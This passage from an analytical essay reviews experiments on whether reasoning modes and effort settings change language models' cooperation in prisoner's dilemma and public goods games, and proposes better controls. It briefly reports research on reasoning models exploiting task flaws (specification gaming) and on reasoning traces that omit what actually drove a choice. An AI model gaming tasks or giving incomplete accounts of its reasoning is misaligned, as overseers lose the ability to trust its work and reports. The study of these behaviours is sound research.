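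It is also unclear whether the Qwen comparison used a single model. Li and Shirado describe the pair as Qwen3-30B without and with extended thinking, which suggests one hybrid model, and they cite the technical report for the original Qwen3 models. But they never name the exact checkpoint they used through Alibaba's service, and Qwen has also released models whose thinking can't be switched off, such as the 235B version in the table above. If the pair consisted of two separate releases, the fall from 100% to 0% would be another comparison between different models, although closely related ones. A single hybrid seems more likely.

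The Claude comparison doesn't have this problem, so its single-round estimate is the safer of the two. It is also much smaller.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash over ten rounds

Affonso's repeated games include two more pairs. The margins below come from the published standard deviations and numbers of trials, assuming the trials are independent.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference in points |
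|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% | −0.5 ± 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% | −2.0 ± 3.5 |

Both differences are compatible with zero. The results rule out a fall of more than about 5 or 6 points, so these null results are fairly informative. Neither model started near 0% or 100%, so floor and ceiling effects on the average are unlikely to have masked a large change.

Because an average over many opponents could hide changes that cancel out, Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated and right after its opponent had defected. With thinking on, Haiku's cooperation rate fell from 68.5% to 67.9% after cooperation and from 5.1% to 3.7% after defection. Gemini's fell more, from 54.0% to 50.1% after cooperation and from 11.1% to 6.6% after defection. Neither model showed a large increase in one rate offsetting a decrease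 in the other.

In both pairs, thinking did raise the scores for strategic depth, which come partly from another game, in which each player tries to guess a fraction of the average guess. So a model can become better at working out what others will do without cooperating noticeably less.

The Gemini comparison may not show the effect of switching thinking on. Google's thinking models think by default, and Affonso doesn't describe turning that off for the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If both versions were thinking, we would expect only a small difference between them. The Haiku comparison is more reliable because Anthropic's models usually think only on request.

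It's hard to say why Haiku barely changed when Qwen3-30B changed completely, because both the models and the games differ. Affonso's prompts specify ten rounds and include the history, so careful reasoning favors keeping a cooperative opponent cooperating. Li and Shirado's prompts leave future interaction uncertain and include no history. Running all four pairs under both sets of prompts could show whether the model or the game is responsible.

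### Tasks in which thinking helps the other side

Thinking can also lead to better results for everyone. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models negotiate in English, German and Italian. In one game, the players divide items such as books, hats and balls, which they value differently. They talk for up to five turns, then submit secret proposals. If the proposals conflict, both get nothing. In another game, each player sees only their own grid of letters, and the two must talk until the grids match. In the third, the players are in a sinking balloon and must agree which items to keep within a weight limit.

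The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often the players completed a game without breaking the rules and how good the outcome was. The table shows averages over the games and languages.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude-4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 (Nvidia) | 10.8 | 15.2 |

The study's two other pairs compare separate models rather than switching thinking on and off in one. Qwen-3's instruction version scored 19.0 and its thinking version 75.0, the largest gain in the study. The only loss was Llama's, from 35.7 for the ordinary model to 15.1 for a version trained further on output from DeepSeek-R1.

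A model can score higher here without being more willing to sacrifice its own points. The balloon game demands the most calculation, because players need to find a valuable set of items that fits the weight limit. In English, reasoning raised Claude-4's score in that game from 26.2 to 83.8, but raised its scores in the other two games by only about 4 points each. GPT-5's largest gain in English was instead in the game about dividing items, where its score rose from 32.3 to 87.9.

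In half of the item games, Hakimov and colleagues told the players to maximise their combined score, so their interests didn't conflict. In the other half, each player maximised their own score, and the researchers measured how close the agreement came to one that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other. A selfish player who calculates well can do well on that measure, so a player who refuses to give away 100 points in a prisoner's dilemma may still be very good at finding a deal that suits both sides.

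*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring sacrifice, although it isn't a game between players. It tests whether an agent will give something up to avoid driving over animals. When the prompt included an instruction about morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 5.4% with reasoning and 60.9% without. When the prompt had no moral instruction, turning reasoning off raised the rates by at most 8 percentage points, but they were already above 90% and had little room to rise.

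Haiku 4.5 is also one of Affonso's models, and turning its thinking on or off in those repeated games changed cooperation by only half a point. The animal task shows that reasoning can still affect Haiku's choices. There, reasoning seems to have helped the model apply an instruction that it otherwise ignored. Affonso's prompts state the rules and payoffs but include no moral instruction.

### What the switch doesn't hold fixed

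A toggle removes the differences between two products, but three things can still vary.

Sampling settings are the easiest to check. Affonso used the same temperature in both modes but a higher output limit with thinking on. Li and Shirado relied mostly on defaults, which a provider may set differently for the two modes. An experimenter can fix the temperature and report how many answers reached the output limit.

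A model may also reason when its thinking is off, by writing out its working in the visible answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) used another language model to check whether Qwen3 models' answers in no-thinking mode contained reasoning even though the thinking block was empty. It concluded that hybrid models suppress reasoning only partly. The evidence comes from mathematics and science questions, which invite more working than a choice between two options.

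Affonso collected more than half a million pieces of visible reasoning from the 25 models, although only three of them count as thinking models in the catalogue. Haiku with thinking off probably wrote out some reasons before choosing, so comparing the two settings may show only what hidden thinking adds to visible reasoning. That added effect could be close to zero even if reasoning in general has a large effect.

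The label "non-reasoning" can be misleading for the same reason. *Used Car Salesbots?* applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with extended thinking off, but the response format in its bargaining experiment starts with a free-form block of reasoning. An experimenter who wants a real "off" condition has to ask for only the choice and check that the model wrote nothing else.

The hardest difference to remove between the two modes is how they were trained. Suppose a developer trained the no-thinking mode mainly on friendly conversation and the thinking mode mainly on mathematics. The no-thinking mode might cooperate more because its training examples were more generous, even if the reasoning text had no influence on the choice. The experimenter would see cooperation fall when thinking was switched on and might wrongly attribute the drop to the reasoning.

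One could test for this by keeping the model in thinking mode but filling the thinking block with text unrelated to the game, much as Wei and colleagues used rows of dots in arithmetic. If cooperation fell as far as it does with real reasoning, the mode would be responsible rather than the content.

### Why the switch can't measure the effect of training

Turning thinking off doesn't undo reasoning training, so switching it on and off in one model provides only the bottom row of the earlier table, Y(b, 0) and Y(b, 1). Measuring the effect of the training also requires a matching model that never received it.

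The bottom row can still put limits on the training effect, because the twin's cooperation rate can't exceed 100%. Under this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its points in 100% of prisoner's dilemma runs with thinking off and 96% with thinking on. Reasoning training therefore can't have lowered the first rate at all, or the second by more than 4 points, give or take a few points of sampling error.

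In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates 39.8% of the time with thinking off, and turning thinking on barely changes that rate. This is almost no evidence of how reasoning training affected cooperation. An otherwise identical model without that training could have cooperated anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the training could have lowered the rate by up to 60 points or raised it by up to 40.

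*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models, and suggests that some differences between them persist when the newer models think less. In one part of the study, models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always did. The newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking budgets. De Melo and colleagues think the newer models may have acquired part of this advantage in training, and they call for an experiment that switches thinking on and off in a fixed checkpoint. That experiment would isolate the effect of thinking, but it would not separate the effect of reasoning training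 from the effects of other differences between the generations.

If the two Qwen3-30B results come from the same model with thinking switched off and on, that model cooperates every time in the prisoner's dilemma when it answers directly and never when it thinks. Reasoning training can't have reduced its cooperation when it answers directly, since that is still 100%. But the drop might occur in any model that writes out the payoffs before choosing, or only in one trained to reason in a particular way. Finding out would require getting a version without that training to reason before it chooses, and checking whether it also stops cooperating.

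## What happens when an ordinary model is told to reason before choosing?

Chain-of-thought prompting can make an ordinary model reason without reasoning training. For a model with weights a, comparing its choices with and without such a prompt measures Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0), the inference effect without reasoning training.

### GPT-4o with five steps, fifteen steps and a second look

Li and Shirado made this comparison with GPT-4o in their single-round public goods game. One run with reasoning goes as follows:

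1. GPT-4o receives the rules and the two options. The prompt gives it no goal.
2. It returns its answer in JSON, a structured text format, with two fields. One holds a list of reasoning steps, whose number the experimenters fix in advance, and the other holds the chosen option.
3. If the list has the wrong number of steps, the experimenters prompt the model again until the number is right.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each condition. In a separate test, they put GPT-4o's first answer back into the conversation and asked the model to review it and decide again.

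| Condition | GPT-4o contributes |
|---|---|
| No reasoning (counted as one step) | 96% |
| Five or six steps | about 36% to 38% |
| Fifteen steps | 33% |
| Second look at its first answer | about 41% |

The second row is a range because the study describes the drop only as "roughly 60%", which could mean a proportion or percentage points. The last row comes from a reported fall of 57.7%, which must be a proportion because with 100 runs any change in percentage points is a whole number.

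When GPT-4o wrote fifteen reasoning steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, a drop of 63 points with a margin of error of about 10. In the same game, o1 contributed in 20% of its runs, so the drop is equal to most of the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. The drop is better evidence about reasoning than that gap is, because it compares GPT-4o with itself rather than with a different model.

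o1 may keep its points for a different reason. Its reasoning training may have made it less likely to contribute even when it answers directly, and this experiment doesn't test that.

### What else the prompt changed

The request for steps changed several things besides the amount of reasoning. The least worrying is that answers with the wrong number of steps were rejected. If those answers were more cooperative than the accepted ones, rejecting them would make reasoning look more harmful to cooperation than it is. But Li and Shirado describe such answers as occasional. Even if GPT-4o had missed the target in one answer out of ten, and had chosen to contribute in all of those answers, the contribution rate at fifteen steps would have been 40% instead of 33%.

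The content of the steps matters more. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, considered the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, and compared the two. In the fifth step, it took account of uncertainty and maximised self-interest. The game's prompt doesn't mention self-interest, so the model seems to have added that goal itself.

In a single round, a player who compares its own payoffs will always find that keeping earns 50 points more than contributing. The experiment might therefore have measured the effect of this comparison, which is only one way a model can use five reasoning steps. GPT-4o might have contributed more if it had considered what the other three players would want, or what happens if everyone reasons the same way. Li and Shirado use the number of steps as a proxy for how much the model deliberates, but GPT-4o chose what to deliberate about,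 and those topics may have changed as the list got longer.

Asking for a list of steps may also lead a model to treat the question like an exam problem with a correct answer. The model would then look for the textbook solution, which in a one-round public goods game is to keep the points.

The second look has a similar problem, because asking someone to reconsider can imply that their first answer was wrong. GPT-4o contributed in nearly all of its first answers, so almost any change had to be to keeping its points. Suppose that GPT-4o switches 60% of the time when asked to reconsider, whatever it answered first. Of the 96 runs in which it first contributed, about 38 would still end in contributing, and of the 4 in which it first kept its points, 2 or 3 would switch to contributing. That makes about 41 in total, which is what Li and Shirado found. To rule this out, an experimenter could start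 from a game in which GPT-4o usually keeps its points. If a second look lowers cooperation there too, the model is doing more than changing its answer on request.

### Seven models told to explain or not to explain

*The Memory Curse* reports a much larger comparison, in which copies of the same model played each other in four games for up to 500 rounds. It varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. Under the standard prompt, the agents were asked to think briefly about the rules, the past rounds and their long-term objective, and to state their reasoning before acting. Under the comparison prompt, they were asked only for an action.

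Both prompts instructed the agents to maximise their total long-run payoff and gave the probability of another round as 99%. Unlike GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's game, these agents started with a selfish goal, but they also had a good reason to keep their partners cooperating, because the game was likely to continue.

Two of the games are new here. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2 points, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. Claiming 4 against a 5 earns 6 points, while matching the 5 earns only 5, so each player has a reason to undercut the other. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 points and mutual defection pays each 4. Defecting on a partner who cooperates earns the first player 20 points but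 the second player only 6. By the usual definition, only the first player faces a social dilemma.

The most striking result comes from this trust game, where Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, shown 80 past rounds, cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But the study chose this game because reasoning reduced Llama's cooperation most there, and it chose a game for each of the other models in the same way. The table compares these worst cases with simple averages over all four games and all nine history lengths, calculated from the study's published rates.

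| Model | Worst game, 80 rounds visible: without → with reasoning | Average of all 36 settings: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% → 6.9% | 96.1% → 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.2% → 8.0% | 90.6% → 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% → 35.3% | 52.8% → 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% → 50.3% | 60.5% → 53.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 69.7% → 45.8% | 60.7% → 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% → 3.4% | 44.7% → 25.3% |
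| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.0% → 4.0% | 63.4% → 61.2% |
| All seven | | 67.0% → 59.9% |

Across all 252 combinations of model, game and history length, reasoning lowered cooperation by an average of 7 points. It lowered the rate in 135 combinations, raised it in 57 and left it unchanged in 60. The study justifies focusing on each model's largest fall by correctly noting that ceiling effects, many of them in the prisoner's dilemma, dilute the average. But this focus excludes every case in which reasoning raised cooperation, and for Gemma and Llama-4-Scout the increases outweigh the decreases.

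### Where reasoning raised cooperation

Google's Gemma-3-12B is the clearest example. Without reasoning, it never contributed in the public goods game at eight of the nine history lengths. With reasoning, it contributed between 53% and 75% of the time when it could see at least two past rounds.

In the traveler's dilemma, reasoning raised Llama-4-Scout's usual claim by only one point, from 4 to 5, but its cooperation rate rose by nearly 100 percentage points because only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. With 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 past rounds visible, it cooperated 0% to 5% of the time without reasoning and 96% to 100% with it. The agents that didn't reason earned almost exactly 4 points per round, so both must have been claiming 4 nearly every time. Leaving out this model's results in this game would increase the average fall in cooperation across the study from 7 percentage points to about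 9.

The figures for the no-reasoning condition may also contain an error. Gemma's one exception in the public goods game is at a history length of 3, where it apparently contributed 79% of the time, compared with 0% at lengths 2 and 5. Several other models' rates at length 3 also look like the reasoning results. If someone entered reasoning data there by mistake, it makes little difference to the average, since the fall is 7.4 points without that column.

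The two GPT-OSS models may have kept reasoning out of sight when told to output only their action. OpenAI trained them to reason before they answer, and their reasoning effort can be lowered but not turned off. *The Memory Curse* doesn't describe how its experiments handled this. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest average fall of any model, and if it reasoned in both conditions, part of that fall came from the wording of the prompt or from reasoning twice. The other five models together fell from 72.1% to 66.6%.

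### One decision or hundreds

How much history the agents could see made a large difference to the effect of reasoning.

| Past rounds visible | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 23.0% |
| 1 to 80 (average) | 68.9% | 64.6% |

When the models saw no history, reasoning lowered cooperation by about 29 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated less, and their average cooperation rate fell from 97% to 43%. When they saw some history, reasoning lowered cooperation by an average of only about 4 points over the four games.

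The rows with no history better show how reasoning affects a single decision, because without history each round is effectively a separate game. They are also the most similar to Li and Shirado's experiment, and the effect is in the same direction in most of the models.

When agents see past rounds, each choice becomes part of the next prompt. If reasoning makes an agent defect slightly more often, its partner sees the defection and may defect in response, and both then reason about a worse history. Llama's fall from 100% to 6.9% could have started with a small difference in the first few rounds. In another model, reasoning could have increased cooperation by helping an agent see why it should repair trust. Either way, the result reflects hundreds of rounds of interaction between two agents. To measure the effect of reasoning on one decision, an experimenter would give the same history to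 an agent that reasons and to one that doesn't, and compare their next moves.

The long histories also make the sample smaller than it looks, because a run can settle into nearly constant cooperation or defection, and the experimenters ran each setting only three times. With 80 rounds visible and no reasoning, Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across runs. One unusual run could change many of the differences between individual settings, so the averages across settings deserve more weight.

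### Do the written reasons produce the choice?

Prompting for reasons clearly changes what some models do, but the reasons themselves may not cause the change. A model might lean towards keeping rather than sharing as soon as the prompt asks for analysis, and then write whatever analysis fits.

Some evidence comes from sorting the reasons into categories and comparing them with the choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose classifier found cooperative arguments far less often in o1-mini's justifications, also counted other arguments. Compared with agents in the groups that sustained cooperation, those in the groups that increasingly defected were 32 percentage points more likely to invoke the Nash equilibrium (the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice). They were also 28 points more likely to argue for free-riding and 27 points more likely to prefer the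 simpler option.

The reasons match the behaviour, but they would match it just as well if the agents chose a contribution first and justified it afterwards. The labels also depend partly on the choices, because a justification often states the decision, and a classifier that reads it is then partly classifying that decision. And since agents could see their own earlier reasons, an early choice could shape the later arguments.

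Counting words has the same weakness. *The Memory Curse* found more forward-looking language, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", in settings where cooperation lasted. But some models that kept cooperating mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning traces. Merely bringing up a partner's betrayal evidently doesn't make a model retaliate. (Its experimenters also trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking traces and saw cooperation rise, but that changes the weights.)

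In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that models' reasoning is integral to their decisions, not a by-product with no function. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and collected nearly 32,000 written rationales. Matches ended at random, and models often faced unfamiliar opponents, so a model couldn't simply recall the right move from its training data.

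Even if a model did not recall its choice, its written reasoning may not have produced it, because a model can respond to a new situation without writing anything. Llama-4-Scout reacted strongly to the history in the trust game when it output only its action and no reasoning. It cooperated 54% of the time with one past round visible and 10% of the time with eighty.

### When the reasons leave out the cause

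A better test is to change something known to affect the choice and see whether the model's reasons mention it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) puts three recent models in a simulated environment where each instance earns credits to pay for its own upkeep. The model chooses between packages of tasks and credits for itself and another instance. In one condition its choices stay private, and in another it learns that future partners will see them.

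They then divided the resulting change in behaviour between responses that gave reputation or reciprocity as a motive and responses that didn't. The contribution of each group is

share of responses in the group × (the group's cooperation rate − the rate when choices are private)

In an invented example, cooperation rises from 40% to 60% when choices become public, and half of the public responses mention reputation. If the responses that mention it cooperate 80% of the time and the rest 40%, the first group accounts for the whole rise, since 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 20 points. If both groups cooperate 60% of the time, each accounts for 10 points, so half of the rise comes from responses that never mention reputation even though it caused the rise.

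For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning trace was available, most of the change in most settings came from responses where the motive appeared in the reasoning. In one of the exceptions, GLM treated a partner differently when the prompt described it as spending spare credits on video games, but this reason didn't clearly appear in the trace when GLM decided whether to give the partner the tasks the partner preferred. For GPT Sol 5.6, the reasoning contained almost no mention of several changes in behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

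For the last two models, Perrault and Wilder could see only summaries of the reasoning, so a missing motive may have been in the full trace. The GLM exception is harder to explain this way, and it shows that even a complete trace can leave out something that changed the choice. When a trace does mention the model's reputation, that doesn't establish that reputation affected the choice, because the model might have chosen the same way without mentioning it.

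### Controls for length and content

To find out what the written steps contribute, an experimenter has to change them directly. *The Memory Curse* used a method on game history that would also work on reasoning. In a trust game with 80 past rounds visible, it replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The prompt stayed the same length, but Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, so the earlier collapse was caused by the history's content rather than its length.

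Three conditions would distinguish between the main explanations for Li and Shirado's game. Each keeps the request for fifteen steps but changes what GPT-4o has written before it chooses.

| What comes before the choice | If cooperation still falls to about 33% |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the experimenter leaves the list blank | The request itself is enough |
| Filler of the same length, such as dots or text about the weather | Length or extra computation is enough |
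| Fifteen steps that discuss only the other players' payoffs | Any reasoning about the game is enough |

If cooperation stays near 96% in all three and falls only when GPT-4o compares its own payoffs, then the content of that comparison causes the drop. Wei and colleagues' result with rows of dots can't replace this test, because a choice between two options might be easier to change than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

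A further experiment could test how much the written reasoning determines the choice. With fifteen reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed its points in 33 of 100 runs and kept them in the other 67. Every run used the same prompt and weights, so before the choice, the runs could differ only in the text the model had written. The experimenter can take each list of steps, remove any sentence that announces the decision, then give GPT-4o the edited list and have it choose again 100 times. If lists from the contributing runs lead to contributing nearly every time, and lists from the other runs almost never do, the text largely determines the choice. If both kinds of list lead to contributing about a third of the time, the text made little difference and the choice was mostly chance.

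Even a clear result wouldn't rule out that GPT-4o settles on a choice in the first step, with a phrase like "my objective is to maximise my points", and then justifies it in the other fourteen. Cutting the lists short would test this. If the choice is already predictable after the first step and the later steps don't change it, those steps are mostly justification.

Editing the argument also tests whether the model's choice depends on it. The experimenter could change only the step that compares payoffs, so that it wrongly says contributing earns 50 points more. A model that relies on its written comparison should now contribute, while one that has already decided should keep its points anyway. The model might also notice the error and correct it, so the experimenter would need to read what it writes next. A second edit that rewords the step without changing its meaning would show whether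 GPT-4o reacts to the changed argument or to any edit of its text.

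## Does more reasoning produce less cooperation?

If reasoning lowers cooperation, more reasoning should usually lower it further. Experimenters can test this by running the same game at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which, like switching thinking on or off, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A steady fall in cooperation across the three levels is also less likely to come from a quirk of one mode than a single difference between on and off.

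Reasoning may still reduce cooperation even if more of it makes no further difference, because the whole drop may come from the first few sentences. GPT-4o's contributions, for example, fell almost as far with five reasoning steps as with fifteen. A model like that might cooperate about equally at low, medium and high effort, and the drop would show up only in comparison with a setting without any reasoning.

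### o3-mini at three effort levels

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' seven-agent public goods game, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, contrary to the paper's main finding that reasoning models cooperate less.

| o3-mini | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | 7% | 0% | 30% |
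| High contributions (15 tokens or more) | 0% | 11% | 66% |
| Average payoff per round | 43.7 | 41.5 | 37.0 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At low reasoning effort, o3-mini's contributions are furthest from those of the traditional models, and at high effort they come within about a token of GPT-4o's 13.7. If the amount of reasoning explained why reasoning models contribute less than traditional ones, o3-mini should be closest to them at low effort instead. The gap between the two groups could still come from the step between no reasoning and a little, which can't be tested with o3-mini because its lowest setting still involves reasoning, or from other differences between the models.

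At high effort, contributions were mostly either large or small, which the average doesn't show. The percentages imply that, of the 105 contributions made by seven agents over 15 rounds, 69 were at least 15 tokens, 31 were at most 5 tokens, and only five were in between. At low and medium effort, the agents mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens. High effort therefore made both generous contributions and free-riding more common, so whether it reduced cooperation depends on which of the two is considered.

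The agents also earned less as they contributed more. Each contributed token creates 0.6 tokens for the group, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution, or 47.5 at high effort. They earned 37.0. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the missing 10.6 tokens per agent per round. The same calculation gives a loss of 1.9 tokens at low effort and 5.2 at medium.

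The high-effort results come from a single run in which agents reacted to each other for 15 rounds. Its 105 decisions are therefore closer to one observation than to 105 independent ones, and the decisions in another run might have split differently. The rise from low to medium effort is more reliable but is less than two tokens.

### Gemini at four levels

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate more when told that the other player thinks as they do. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The model is told to maximise its own points and given a similarity score between 0% and 100%.

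Suppose a player treats the score s as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other player to defect. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so the player should cooperate when s is above 50%.

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four effort levels and found broadly similar behaviour at all of them. The main difference was how abruptly the model switched from defecting to cooperating as the score rose. The switch was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, where the model defected below 50% and cooperated above it. A sharper switch can lower cooperation below the threshold and raise it above, so even if average cooperation over all scores fell, that would not mean more reasoning reduced cooperation at every score.

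The comparison has two weaknesses. At the lowest level, the researchers removed reasoning and also changed the prompt to ask only for a decision. Either change could explain a difference between that level and the next. They also collected only ten answers per score, too few to detect small differences between levels.

An ordinary prisoner's dilemma would have been even less informative for this model. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, Gemini defected essentially every time at low reasoning effort, so cooperation had almost no room to fall with more reasoning.

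### Minimum effort in the harmony game

The reduced-thinking test by de Melo and colleagues has the opposite problem. They set Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 to minimum effort, but only in the harmony game, where cooperating earns 8 or 7 points and defecting earns 7 or 3. Each model played one game in each of 18 conditions. The models always cooperated, except when Claude defected in round five after its partner had defected four times in a row. Part of its explanation was that defecting might push the partner to cooperate.

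Players lose no points by cooperating in this game, so the result mainly shows that these models need little reasoning to identify which option earns more points. It can't show whether they would give up points for someone else.

The same experiment incidentally varied the amount of reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. In every condition, Claude played five games at its "max" reasoning setting and five at "high". The published cooperation rates pool the two settings. Separating them would give 90 games per setting, but both settings are near the top of the scale.

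Research on a related behaviour suggests that the direction of the effect may vary by task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. All six models with an effort setting did this more at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model also exploited flaws less with more reasoning in at least one task.

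### A setting is not a dose

An effort setting guides how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the amount. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page for developers, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Token budgets are often inexact too. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget for Claude models as a target that actual use may miss.

Sometimes the setting has almost no effect on how long a model reasons. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of searching text, raised the budget from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, but the model typically used only 600 to 850. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) ran OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models at three effort levels, and on arithmetic problems the traces were about equally long at low and high effort. Finding no change in cooperation under such conditions would not show whether reasoning affects cooperation, because the amount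 of reasoning would hardly have changed.

The setting can make a large difference in games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports the output per move in tic-tac-toe.

| Tokens per move | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 played Avalon, a game of hidden roles and deception. It averaged 7.5 seconds of reasoning per decision at low effort and 107 seconds at high effort.

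The effort labels also don't mean the same thing for different models. In the tic-tac-toe figures, GPT-5 nano wrote more at low effort than GPT-5 mini did at medium. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer, so an agent that plays a repeated game in a single conversation may reason less in round 15 than in round 1 at the same setting. Experimenters can check this because Anthropic's interface reports the number of thinking tokens in each response.

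### Why long traces may go with defection

Comparing cooperation after long and short traces, regardless of effort setting, may not isolate the effect of reasoning, because models reason for longer on harder cases, which may differ in other ways. Hu and Wang found that the problems that took people longest also produced the longest traces at every effort level. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also found that GPT-OSS-20B's token counts rose with human response times at both low and high effort.

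In a social dilemma, a hard case might be one in which a previously cooperative partner has just defected. That defection gives the model more to reason about and also a reason to defect in return. Longer reasoning traces would then correlate with defection even if their length did not affect the choice.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which tested models on what people in a story believe about each other's beliefs. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Those errors were most common on the questions with the most layers of belief, so question difficulty could explain both the length and the errors.

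Gong and colleagues then varied reasoning effort on the same questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest level to 69.3% at the highest. This is better evidence, because the questions were equally hard at each level. However, they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. In English that is very roughly 8,000 characters, close to where R1's errors cluster, so some of the long wrong answers may be unfinished. If the limit also applied to o3, it would have cut off more answers at high effort than at low.

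### People who missed the deadline

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied whether people are more generous if they decide quickly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), whose title Li and Shirado later adapted, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had people play a public goods game in groups of four. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those who decided quickly contributed more.

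In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen led a joint *Registered Replication Report* in which 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. About 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. The table shows how much more the time-pressure group contributed than the group that had to wait, in percentage points of the money they could give.

| | 2012 experiment | 2017 replication |
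|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

Random assignment had made the two groups comparable. Leaving out those who missed the deadline undid this by removing most of the slow deciders from the time-pressure group and very few people from the other. If people who find the decision easy also tend to give more, the remaining time-pressure group will look generous even if the deadline changed nobody's choice.

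Later meta-analyses didn't settle the question. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, in games where giving couldn't benefit the giver later. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments and found a weaker effect, which could no longer be detected without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion.

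An experimenter would make the same mistake with language models by discarding high-effort runs with short traces because the model "didn't really reason."

### Using the effort setting as an instrument

Economists have a way to estimate the effect of a dose that subjects partly choose for themselves. They look for an instrument, something that changes the dose but is unrelated to the subjects' other characteristics. An effort setting can serve as one if the experimenter assigns it to each run at random. The simplest estimate is the Wald estimator, which divides the change in the outcome by the change in the dose:

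effect per token = (cooperation rate at high effort − cooperation rate at low effort) / (average tokens at high effort − average tokens at low effort)

Every run counts under the setting the experimenter assigned, however long its trace turned out to be.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter gives a model each of two histories equally often and assigns low or high effort at random.

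| Invented figures | Tokens, low effort | Tokens, high effort | Cooperation, low effort | Cooperation, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has just cooperated | 500 | 1,000 | 90% | 89% |
| Partner has just defected | 2,000 | 4,500 | 30% | 25% |
| Average | 1,250 | 2,750 | 60% | 57% |

In the low-effort runs alone, an extra 1,500 tokens is associated with 60 points less cooperation, or 40 points per 1,000 tokens. The partner's behavior explains nearly all of that difference. The Wald estimator gives −3 / 1,500, a fall of 2 points per 1,000 tokens, which is the effect built into the example.

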